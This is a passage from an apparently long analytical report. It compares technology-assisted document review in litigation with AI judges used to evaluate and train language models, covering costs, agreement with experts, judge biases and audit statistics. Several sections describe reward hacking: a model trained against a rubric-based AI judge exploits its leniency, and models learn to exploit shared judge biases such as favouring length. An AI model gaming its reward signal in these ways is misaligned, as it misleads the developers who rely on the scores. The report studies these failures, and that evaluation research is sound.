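| Contract reviewers and their support | $216,252 | 27% |
| Law firms' second review and supervision | $225,658 | 29% |
| Log of privileged documents | $42,481 | 5% |
| Project management | $67,022 | 8% |
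| Processing, hosting and production | $171,999 | 22% |
| Court motions | $68,288 | 9% |

With the software, the contract lawyers did not have to read about 76% of the documents, slightly more than RAND's three-quarters target. At the same $2.24 a document, reading all 322,524 would have cost about $724,000, so TAR saved up to $551,000 on the first pass. But it did not reduce the project's other costs in the same way. Assuming those would have been the same without TAR, the whole project would have cost about $1.3 million, and the overall saving was about 41%. Even this figure is probably too high, because the vendor also removed duplicates and documents from the wrong dates, which nobody would have needed to read anyway.

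Lawson's own vendor was H5, which had done so well at TREC. One of its directors said H5 could have done the work for $209,000 by simple learning, with 12,000 training documents. That price excluded privilege review. Spirit's vendor answered that Spirit's outside lawyers would have had to do the training, at a cost of about $96,000 if they read 50 documents an hour at $400 an hour. Yang and colleagues modelled this trade-off, in which expensive training can wipe out the savings from a cheaper second phase. H5's estimate did not persuade Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell, partly because H5 had not proposed simple learning before the review began.

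### Why Lawson had to pay

Producing parties normally pay for their own searches, but Rule 26(c) lets a court shift the cost to protect them from undue expense. Mitchell accepted that $600,000, the estimate at the time, was not necessarily unreasonable in a case worth tens of millions. She based her decision on how much the review added. Spirit had already interviewed employees and collected about 40,000 pages from them on the same subject, and Lawson had continued with TAR after repeated samples turned up few responsive documents. She ordered him to pay $754,029, and later another $94,407 for the cost of arguing over the bill.

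Lawson attached 95 exhibits to his motion for judgment without a trial. One came from the TAR review, and it concerned when he had begun thinking about retirement. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas upheld the amount and noted that none of the TAR documents had been essential to the outcome.

Lawson's behaviour also shows how much a party's requests depend on who pays. After Spirit reached 85% recall, Lawson asked for roughly 1,850 more documents that first-pass reviewers had marked as possibly responsive. Mitchell refused, in part because Lawson would not pay for Spirit to check and produce them.

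The estimated 41% saving is relative to having people read the whole collection, but Spirit wanted to drop the search and continue with interviews. Compared with that plan, TAR added most of $754,000 to the cost of the case, because it made searching 322,000 mostly irrelevant documents seem affordable.

### Total spending and the growth of data

RAND's 2012 study found that review accounted for 73% of the cost of producing documents, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Ahmadia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public information on the cost of lawyers' review was still limited. In *Lawson*, review accounted for 67% of the claimed bill excluding the motions, or 76% with project management included. Those shares are close to RAND's, even though people read only a quarter of the documents. One case cannot establish a trend, and Spirit's claim left out the cost of collecting the files, which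 RAND counted, but the case shows that review can remain the largest expense after software has removed most of the reading.

Surveys suggest that the amount of data kept growing. In eDiscovery Today's *Ninth Annual eDiscovery Unfiltered Report from Ari Kaplan Advisors* (2023), 83% of participants said that a typical case involved more data than a year earlier. The report's percentages are consistent with a sample of about 30 people, and they do not show how much the data grew. In the first half of 2026, more than half of respondents to a survey in ComplexDiscovery's *Confidence cools, commitment holds* (2026) named the types and volumes of data as their main challenge.

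Cheaper review can also lead opponents to ask for more. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026), in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, report that US prosecutors sometimes insist that companies run generative AI on their files before narrowing them with a keyword search. The two lawyers advise companies under investigation, so they have an interest in resisting such demands. But they are right that, however cheaply a model reads the files, someone still has to collect, process and store them, and those costs rise with every file added.

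So growing data may well have absorbed much of the savings, but we can't tell how much without figures for total spending and the number of documents per case. Clients still complain about the price. In a Deloitte survey, more than twice as many respondents named high cost as a problem in document review as named the quality of the work. ComplexDiscovery's *From deployment to discipline* (2026) reports that only 6% of respondents called cost savings the main benefit of AI, down from 18% a year earlier. Judging by the percentages, that 6% was three people out of 49, and respondents who chose better service as the main benefit may have saved money too.

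### What a language model charges

The most recent prices come from a survey that ComplexDiscovery conducted between August and November 2026. It drew 47 responses, nearly half from law firms. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) explains that respondents chose from preset price ranges and that nobody checked their answers against invoices.

| Compared with | Answers pricing both | Language model clearly cheaper | Ranges meet at 50 cents | Impossible to rank |
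|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers on site | 23 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyers working remotely | 24 | 15 | 4 | 5 |

No respondent put review with a language model in a higher range than review by lawyers. The sample is tiny, and Robinson, who founded ComplexDiscovery, is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells both kinds of review. Some respondents have ties to either company. But the answers agree on the direction, and it would be surprising if a language model still cost more per document than a lawyer.

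A low price per document can still lead to a high bill, because a model may read far more documents than people would. If a language model had read all 322,524 documents in *Lawson* at 50 cents each, it would have cost about $161,000, only $11,000 less than the contract lawyers charged to read the 76,802 that reached them. Running the model on just those 76,802 would have cost about $38,000, but would still have required the older software to choose them.

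Most of the bill would also remain, because the contract lawyers' first pass accounted for only 23% of what Lawson had to pay. Even a free model would have saved at most that much if everything else stayed the same. Someone must also write and test the prompt, deal with files the model cannot read, and judge a validation sample. If the model marks many unresponsive documents as responsive, the lawyers who check its output will have more to read, and their time costs several times as much as a contract reviewer's.

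### The reviewers

Journalists and consultants predicted the end of human document review before most lawyers had tried the software. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2011 New York Times headline about cheaper software replacing "armies of expensive lawyers" and a 2016 report of a Deloitte forecast that automation would take over more than 100,000 legal jobs. The law professor Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy were more cautious. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, they estimated that adopting all the new legal technology at once would cut lawyers' hours by about 13%. But lawyers at large firms were by then spending only about 4% of their time on document review, partly because firms had already passed so much of it to contract lawyers and vendors. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the effect on contract lawyers and vendors' staff,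 who were most exposed to the change.

There is no good count of contract reviewers. In 2014 one job site, the Posse List, had more than 14,000 contract lawyers looking for work. It later said that better technology had reduced the need for large numbers of them and increased demand for people who could manage electronic evidence. Keeling and colleagues conclude that there are fewer contract lawyers and more consultants and e-discovery companies. Their conclusion is plausible, but a job site's description of its market is weak evidence, and cheaper reviewers abroad or fewer large cases could also explain a fall in numbers.

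Hourly rates are better documented, because courts have to decide whether they are reasonable. Mitchell cited a 2011 article that put the rate for contract reviewers at $40 to $65 an hour, and rulings from 2014 to 2019 that accepted rates between $46 and $75. Spirit's $55 was close to the middle of the 2011 range, so rates seem to have barely changed in eight years and probably fell after adjusting for inflation. These are the prices clients paid, and the reviewers earned less.

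The *Lawson* invoices also show how the work changed. Besides deciding whether each document was responsive, the contract lawyers trained the software, looked for privileged material and chose between two levels of confidentiality. A specialist who tracked the software's accuracy billed $200 an hour. A project manager who drew samples and estimated richness billed nearly 300 hours at $250 an hour, more than four times the usual reviewer's rate. The software created these jobs, but there were only a few, compared with seventeen reviewers.

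Language models threaten the remaining first-pass work more directly, because they do not need reviewers to label thousands of examples. In Redgrave's 2026 test, the review with a language model took 18 hours of lawyers' time instead of 1,123. If such reviews become common, agencies will need far fewer people. But respondents to the 2026 pricing survey still quoted prices for review by lawyers, and four out of five people in Austin's survey were not yet using generative AI in most of their cases.

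### The case for a human check

Keeling and colleagues argued in 2020 that people should still read the documents the software selects. One was a litigator, another ran discovery for AT&T, and two were data analytics consultants. They used predictive coding in almost all their own cases, but pointed out that the famous early studies had not shown that software could work without people.

They also presented new data from real cases, in which precision came close to 100% when lawyers who knew the subject checked the software's selections. High precision spares a requesting party irrelevant documents, such as the millions that United sent to airline passengers. But this check cannot recover documents the software missed, and it can discard many responsive ones, as it did in the Redgrave test that Keeling later helped run.

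They also found that predictive coding missed many of the documents that lawyers later used as exhibits. This supports the complaint that recall gives a trivial email the same weight as a decisive one. The finding is less convincing as a comparison of people and software, because lawyers chose the exhibits, and any equally useful documents they overlooked are left out.

Their argument about privilege is stronger. Producing an irrelevant email usually does a company little harm, but handing over its lawyers' advice may damage its case and force it to fight to get the document back. Spirit's log of privileged documents from the TAR review had 1,077 entries, and Lawson might have received any of those documents if nobody had checked. Mitchell accepted this as a reason to use experienced lawyers for the second review, although she cut the rates of three whose only part in the TAR work had been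 reading documents. A party can let software make the final decision on responsiveness and still have people check for privilege, which would keep human review where mistakes do the most harm.

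## How AI feedback replaced expert judgment on long tasks, 2022 to 2026

Companies that train AI models also started by paying people to read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains its main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Predictive coding extends lawyers' decisions to documents they haven't read in much the same way.

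In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels of harmful answers with AI feedback. They wrote a short list of principles, had a model produce two answers to each request, and asked an AI evaluator which answer fitted the principles better. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that models trained on AI feedback did about as well as models trained on human feedback at summarizing and at helpful and harmless conversation. AI feedback improved a model even when the judge was an exact copy of that model from before this training.

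*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. When many people judge, their careless mistakes partly cancel out, but a judge that always makes the same mistake passes it on to the model with every example.

These early tests used short answers that a person could read quickly. Developers can check some longer work automatically, without a judge, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known one or by running a program's tests. But there is no automatic check for whether a market report answers the client's question, and code that passes its tests may still lack something the customer asked for.

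### How a judge scores long work

The simplest kind of judge takes the request and the finished work and gives one overall score, for example from 1 to 10. Other judges compare two pieces of work and pick the better one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of the second kind, which OpenAI built for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional nine and a half hours on average and often involve spreadsheets, slides or drawings. The judge is based on GPT-5 and predicts which of two results a professional would prefer. It can run Python code but has no internet access. OpenAI excluded 12 tasks that the judge could not grade reliably.

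A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, asked AI systems in *PaperBench* to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers, which takes an expert at least several days per paper. They worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 in total across the papers. Each of the smallest requirements is graded as met or not met, and the final score is a weighted average. For example, if the main experiment counts twice as much as a side experiment, and a submission meets 60% of the requirements for the first and 30% for the second, it scores 50%.

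Before the judge starts, a separate program runs the submitted code on a clean machine so the judge can also inspect the results. The judge then decides each requirement separately. A whole submission is often too long for the model, so the judge first selects the ten files that seem most relevant. The judge's decisions had an F1 score of 83% against human grades on five partly completed projects.

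With a rubric, experts no longer have to read every submission, but they have to define good work in advance. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval. Senior lawyers do similar work when they write a review protocol.

### Agent runs

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, often in hundreds of steps, and a judge may have to assess the steps as well as the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA in *OSWorld-Pro*, using recordings of agents operating desktop software. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step, trained annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same recordings independently, which shows how closely a second person agrees with the annotators.

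The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers, for the reviewers and for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | Second person | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
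| Average | 95.4 | 82.0 |

The judge identified completed subgoals almost as well as a person did, but it was poor at identifying impossible ones. People marked 15.3% of subgoals as impossible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. Its score of 61.9 on that question is weak, since a judge that called every subgoal possible would score about 46. The same model scored higher, at 67.5, with reasoning switched off. A developer could reasonably use this judge to count completed subgoals, but has reason to be wary of its explanation of why an agent got stuck.

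Two smaller studies fit this pattern. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an AI judge answered narrow factual questions about agents' behavior, such as whether one agent had asked another for a favor, and was right 92% to 98% of the time on 50 cases. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measured agreement between AI judges and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of an agent's final answer, but only 0.48 on whether its plan for checking that answer was sound. People also agreed with one another less about the plans than about the answers.

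### Code changes

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) reports the best result on long tasks. The study used 43 requests for changes to existing company software, with a median of 1,465 changed lines across 15 files. Experts approved a checklist of 750 requirements before any agent started work. For each requirement, a program gathers the relevant code. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then decides whether the code meets each condition and cites its evidence, and a fixed rule turns these answers into "covered", "partial" or "missing".

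Liu and colleagues removed parts of this method one at a time and also tried simpler judges:

| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 95.2% |
| Whole code change instead of selected code | 87.7% |
| Judge gives the verdict directly, without the fixed rule | 76.3% |
| No detailed conditions | 70.3% |
| Plain judge | 77.6% |
| Plain judge with the detailed conditions | 76.0% |
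| Judge with the conditions that searches the code itself | 78.0% |

Combining precise conditions with selected evidence and a fixed rule for the verdict produced the gain. Giving a plain judge the detailed conditions did not help, and letting it search the code made little difference.

But 95.2% is probably too high. The three experts who set the standard saw the assigned verdicts and the cited evidence, as Redgrave's expert did on his second look, and judged whether the verdicts were justified. Seeing the verdicts may have biased them toward agreeing. Any such bias would also have lowered the simpler judges' scores, because Liu and colleagues measured every method against the same expert decisions.

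Their tests with deliberately bad code do not depend on those experts. When a change contained the expected names but no working code behind them, the judge gave full credit for none of 54 requirements and partial credit for three. The judge was also fairly consistent, with an average score that stayed between 66.4 and 66.7 out of 100 over three rounds of judging the same code.

The judge agreed with the experts on 95.2% of single requirements, but a task has about 17 requirements on average. If the errors were independent, the judge would match the experts on every requirement in only about 43% of tasks (0.952¹⁷). These errors have little effect on an average score, but they matter a lot when deciding whether a piece of work is complete.

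### Reports and other long documents

AI judges do worse when they assess a long document as a whole. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,944 test cases with expert judgments, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. The documents averaged about 9,250 tokens, or very roughly 7,000 English words. Eight AI judges assessed them with and without rubrics and reference answers. The average combination of judge and setup agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best agreed 67% of the time. Guessing between two documents would give about 50%. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

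Extra guidance helped most when the question had a clear answer. When judges decided whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the right answer, giving them a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. A rubric raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but only from 42% to 48% on another set that kept the tables, figures and layout of real documents.

In one example of what can go wrong, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered software commands and much else but included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge gave it 9.26, and human experts gave it 5.87.

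AI judges' low agreement with experts is partly due to disagreement among the experts themselves. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI had two experts rank each of 200 sets of three scientific reports. The experts agreed on 55% of the resulting pairs, and the AI judge agreed with an expert on 51.6%. The table gives similar comparisons, and its last three rows come from earlier studies that Hwang and colleagues list.

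| Work compared | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports (Hwang and colleagues) | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Professional tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Answers to research questions (ResearchQA) | 75% | 84% |
| Scientific answers (OpenScholar) | 50% | 68% |
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 71.3% | 68.4% |

The rows cannot be compared with one another, because the studies treat ties differently and agreement falls when the competing systems are about equally good. In most rows, the judge agrees with an expert slightly less often than a second expert does. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found the judge agreeing more often, at 68% against 58%, but on only ten pairs of reports. OpenAI's scoring gives half credit when only one side calls a tie, so flipping a coin would score 50% on its tasks. The judge scored 15.7 points above chance, about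 three-quarters of the experts' 20.8-point margin. OpenAI still does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

An AI judge can agree with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other and still get clear cases wrong. When Hwang's two experts agreed on a pair, the judge gave the same answer only 62.4% of the time. Its mistakes mattered less when Hwang and colleagues averaged over many reports to rank the systems that wrote them. The judge's rank correlation with the experts was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for whole systems. The system-level correlation rose to 0.70 when they excluded one system that the judge consistently rated higher than the experts did.

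Studies that show people the judge's scores get very different results. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw a judge's scores and reasons for 254 rubric items and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. Hwang's experts first marked irrelevant passages themselves, then saw the judge's reasons where its answer differed from theirs. They insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a defensible alternative. Experts who knew the topic less well switched more often. Calling a score reasonable is therefore much weaker evidence than giving the same score independently.

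Developers use these judges despite their errors because expert time is scarce and expensive. OpenAI's experts took more than an hour to make one comparison of professional work. Grading one PaperBench submission took experts tens of hours, while the judge graded one for about $66. NVIDIA's annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each agent task, and the best judge assessed all 305 tasks for about $250, or 82 cents each. Developers could pay a high hourly rate to have a sample of the judge's decisions checked and still save a lot of money, as long as they do not need a new rubric for every task.

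### Which experts, and whose work

An AI judge's score can depend as much on the choice of experts as on the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with medical experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority on only 51%. The Verizon reviewers' recall had shifted similarly when Oot's rulings replaced the original decisions.

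When experts disagree for good reason, AI judges may all take the same side. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the disputed answers, two examiners read the grading rules one way and the third read them another way. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Three leading models agreed with one another far more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who saw only the models' scores would not know that the examiners disagreed.

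Agreement among AI judges is poor evidence that they are right. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On answer quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the level of agreement among the people themselves, but on two more subjective criteria it was 58% and 66%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to improve rubrics by clarifying their wording without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

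Narrow questions also give better results in law. On open-ended legal tasks in *LexRubric* (2026), a fairly small model agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items (kappa 0.59). But an AI judge that works well on human writing may do worse on the AI output it has to assess in training. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, judge and human scores for a correct result correlated at 0.76 on answers by people and 0.62 on answers by language models.

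### Measured biases

AI judges tend to favor longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared 12 AI judges with people and found that, on 11 of 13 measures, more than half of the judges preferred the longer answer more often than people did. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters, presumably because people also consider whether the extra words are useful.

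Longer answers are often more detailed, and detail alone can mislead an AI judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on questions about images. When the more informative-looking answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges had apparently relied more on how informative an answer looked than on the image.

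Many AI judges also favor answers from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* found this for most of the pairs it tested, after allowing for the preferences of people and unrelated judges. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated an advantage of 0.411 for models from the judge's own company, using GPT-4 as the judge on an older set of conversations. If that number is in log-odds, as is usual for such comparisons, a related model that would otherwise win half the time would win 60% of the time. OpenAI's judge for professional tasks likewise agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's own stronger models.

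The evidence on confident reasoning is less precise. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, but describes the size of the effect only as variable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that judges may also overlook a faulty step if the conclusion is correct. It also lists biases toward fake references and rich formatting, which sway people as well.

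Some biases are easy to detect. Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two documents and counted how often an AI judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different document. On creative writing, this happened in 11% of pairs for Kimi K2.6 and 79% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. Running every comparison in both orders removes most of this effect. Adding more judges does not remove a bias they share, and a model can learn to exploit that bias in training.

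### Search researchers debate their own yardstick

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about AI judges with unusual care, because their field depends on human relevance judgments. The organizers of TREC, which also ran the Legal Track, use these judgments to score every competing system. A language model could make far more of these judgments than people can.

There is a good case for letting language models judge relevance in place of people. Studies cited in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that models did about as well as TREC's assessors and clearly better than crowd workers. Models are also often more self-consistent than people, according to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). The ranking of competing search systems usually changes little when model judgments replace human ones, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026)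 cites rank correlations of 0.8 or higher.

The main objection to AI judges is that judging and searching are the same task. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) quotes critics who call both "essentially predictions of relevance". If a search system uses the same model as the judge, the judge will tend to approve the system's choices, including the wrong ones.

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz built a search system for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval for AI-written answers, using the same approach as the track's automatic judge. According to *Judging the Judges* (2025), the system did consistently better under the automatic judgments than under human ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that one system containing an AI judge scored 0.81 under automatic judgments and 0.63 under human ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. It also describes a wider test in which researchers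 used the automatic judge to reorder the results of all the competing systems. The results improved under human judgments too, but by less than under the automatic judge's own scores.

A high rank correlation does not show that a model can replace human assessors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* points out that a high correlation is easy to achieve when the competition includes many good and bad systems, but developers usually need to compare a few of the best. Models also tend to be more lenient than people, and adding the word "relevant" to a document can make a model more likely to judge it relevant.

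In a direct test at TREC in 2025, five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance judgments, and the best agreed with human assessors on only 30% to 34% of decisions, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Automatic judges could still rank search systems correctly if their mistakes affected all systems alike. But a lawyer producing particular documents, or a developer training a model on particular scores, needs the individual decisions to be right.

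Some researchers have returned to methods that resemble TAR. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) argues for training a separate classifier on human judgments for each topic. *LLMs as Assessors* proposes using the model's judgments where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to people. That would save most of the human work, but only if the model's confidence is low on the documents where people would overrule it.

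## Where the legal precedent fits AI feedback and where it does not

Lawyers who use software to classify documents and developers who use an AI judge to score long tasks both replace expert decisions with cheaper ones and, if they are careful, have experts check a sample. The precedent fits best when a developer uses the judge to measure a finished model, and less well when the developer trains the model on the judge's scores, because the judge's mistakes then affect what the model learns.

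### A noisy human baseline

Defenders of TAR only had to show that software did no worse than the reviewers it replaced. AI developers can make the same argument, since experts also disagree about reports and professional work. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with experts on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. In many cases, AI judges agree with an expert almost as often as a second expert does.

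Cormack and Grossman point out that, in the Redgrave data, their classifier agreed with the expert more closely than did the first-pass reviewers who had trained it. The gap was small (an overlap of 36% against 32%) and may be due to chance, but it matches their earlier results. A plausible explanation is that careless mistakes go in different directions, so a classifier that learns from 2,000 decisions partly averages them out. A model trained on noisy feedback could likewise end up performing better than those who gave the feedback.

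Averaging many labels does not remove an error they share. Suppose a team of reviewers and an AI judge each make the wrong choice in 30% of comparisons. If the reviewers' errors are scattered, they mostly slow training down, but if the judge's errors all favor longer answers, the model learns to write longer answers. A developer who looks only at agreement rates cannot tell these cases apart. Matching the human agreement rate is therefore a reasonable standard for a judge used to evaluate a model, but it is not enough for a judge used to train one.

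### Checks that miss the same errors

Redgrave's managed review scored 100% on a sample of the documents it had discarded, but 64% on a sample of all the documents. Cameron therefore concluded that a test has to cover the whole process, including both the people and the software.

A developer can make the opposite mistake by sending experts only the runs that the AI judge has flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no calculation on such a sample can put an upper limit on how many defective runs the judge missed, because the flagged runs would look the same whether all the unflagged runs were defective or none were.

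A check can also fail because it uses the same instructions as the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using an AI judge with a rubric for each question. Strong AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, but strong judges without the rubrics preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No human expert settled which judges were right, but the judges without rubrics preferred the less wordy original even though AI judges usually favor longer answers.

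High recall can be misleading as well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in a customer-support agent's correct runs and showed an AI judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault did not change the reply, but the judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs. It was given the same text with and without these faults, so it could not have detected them and was flagging many correct runs too. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the correct versions, which brings its score on these faults to zero. United's high recall in the airline case was similarly misleading because most of what it produced was irrelevant.

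Developers can avoid these blind spots more easily than litigants can. They usually have every run the judge scored, and no opponent is trying to withhold any. They can also generate new runs and plant known faults, as Mohammadi did, though planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make. Researchers have often not checked what judges miss. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customer transactions, observes that much of the research instead tests whether a judge ranks answers as people would.

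### Instructions in place of examples

Technology-assisted review and AI feedback both began by training software on examples of human decisions. Both now rely more on written instructions, which critics can read and object to before anyone uses them.

A judge can still misapply written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit for a criterion that all three judges on a stronger panel marked as unmet. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left out. In the other 29%, it accepted something related or too general. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as a strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some of the mistakes over partly met criteria,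 but would do little about the others.

Rewording the instructions does not always help either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that several revisions of a rubric failed to improve an LLM judge's agreement with reference scores, but requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions against generalizing from these results. People had scored only 15 of the 54 code projects in the test. A model calibrated on those scores had labeled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement was between two models.

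Omissions from the instructions also do more damage in training than in legal review. A lawyer who leaves a category of documents out of a prompt may miss those documents, but a developer whose rubrics reward completeness and include little about accuracy may get a model that is less accurate on every question.

### The cost of proof

AI feedback, like technology-assisted review, lowers the cost of making judgments, which makes the cost of proving them accurate more noticeable. The problem is larger for AI judges because an expert can need hours to check a single score.

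Suppose that a developer wants to know what share of serious defects its judge catches. This is the judge's recall. If the true figure is 80%, then estimating it to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 62 defective cases:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² = 61.5

If 5% of runs are defective, experts have to check about 1,240 random runs to find 62 defective ones. The table compares this audit with one of the same size in document review, where experts look for responsive documents instead of defective runs. The rates, checking times and hourly price are assumptions.

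| | Documents | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to check | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| Time per case | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Expert time | 21 hours | 2,480 hours |
| Cost at $200 an hour | About $4,100 | $496,000 |

The statistics are identical, but the second audit takes 120 times as long, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Two hours is a low estimate, since experts took tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench submission. Estimating recall to within five percentage points would take four times as many cases and almost 10,000 hours.

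The audit sample does not have to grow with the number of runs, so the developer could pay for it only once. If the judge scores a million runs, the audit costs about 50 cents a run. Large document reviews benefit in the same way. But the saving depends on the judge continuing to make the same mistakes at the same rate, and training rewards the model for exploiting those mistakes.

### Ways to use fewer experts

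The *Broiler Chicken* protocol sampled separately from the documents that a review had accepted and rejected. A developer can do the same with an AI judge's verdicts, but this saves little in the following example. Suppose the judge scores 100,000 runs, of which 5,000 are defective. It correctly flags 4,000 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs, or 4,750. The other 1,000 defective runs make up 1.1% of the 91,250 runs it passes.

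By the usual approximation, the most efficient sample has about 114 flagged runs and 990 passed ones, a total of 1,104, which is only 11% fewer than a simple random sample. Most of the reviewing goes into finding the rare defects that the judge missed, and the verdict alone doesn't show which passed runs contain them. A finer score would help more. If 80% of the missed defects were in the most suspicious tenth of the passed runs, about 590 cases would be enough, but the developer would need to know that before dividing up the sample.

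Another approach combines a few expert labels with many AI ones. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of all runs. Experts check a random 500 of them and pass 83%, while the AI judge passed 91% of the same 500. The AI judge's pass rate was eight points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all runs is 82%. The correction removes the AI judge's bias on average, whatever caused it, but its precision depends on how closely the AI judge's verdicts follow the experts'.

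Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that this kind of correction can save. Even with unlimited AI labels, each expert label is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels used on their own, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model succeeds at its task (and at least half the time). A developer can then save at most half the expert labels.

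This limit applies to the judge in the audit example, which agrees with the experts on 94.25% of runs when the model succeeds on 95%. Its ρ² is about 0.33, so the developer would still need about two-thirds of the expert labels to estimate how often the model fails. A judge that passed every run would agree with the experts slightly more often, on 95% of runs. Because the judge makes more errors than the model has failures, its verdicts are a poor guide to the number of failures.

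The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each expert label worth up to four labels used without a judge. This can happen when work is much easier to check than to do, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of a label only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models in those tests are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models a developer uses. The proof covers estimates of a model's average score from a random sample, and does not limit how useful a judge can be for finding individual defects.

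Other methods use the judge's error rates directly. In the simplest version, the true defect rate is

(flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

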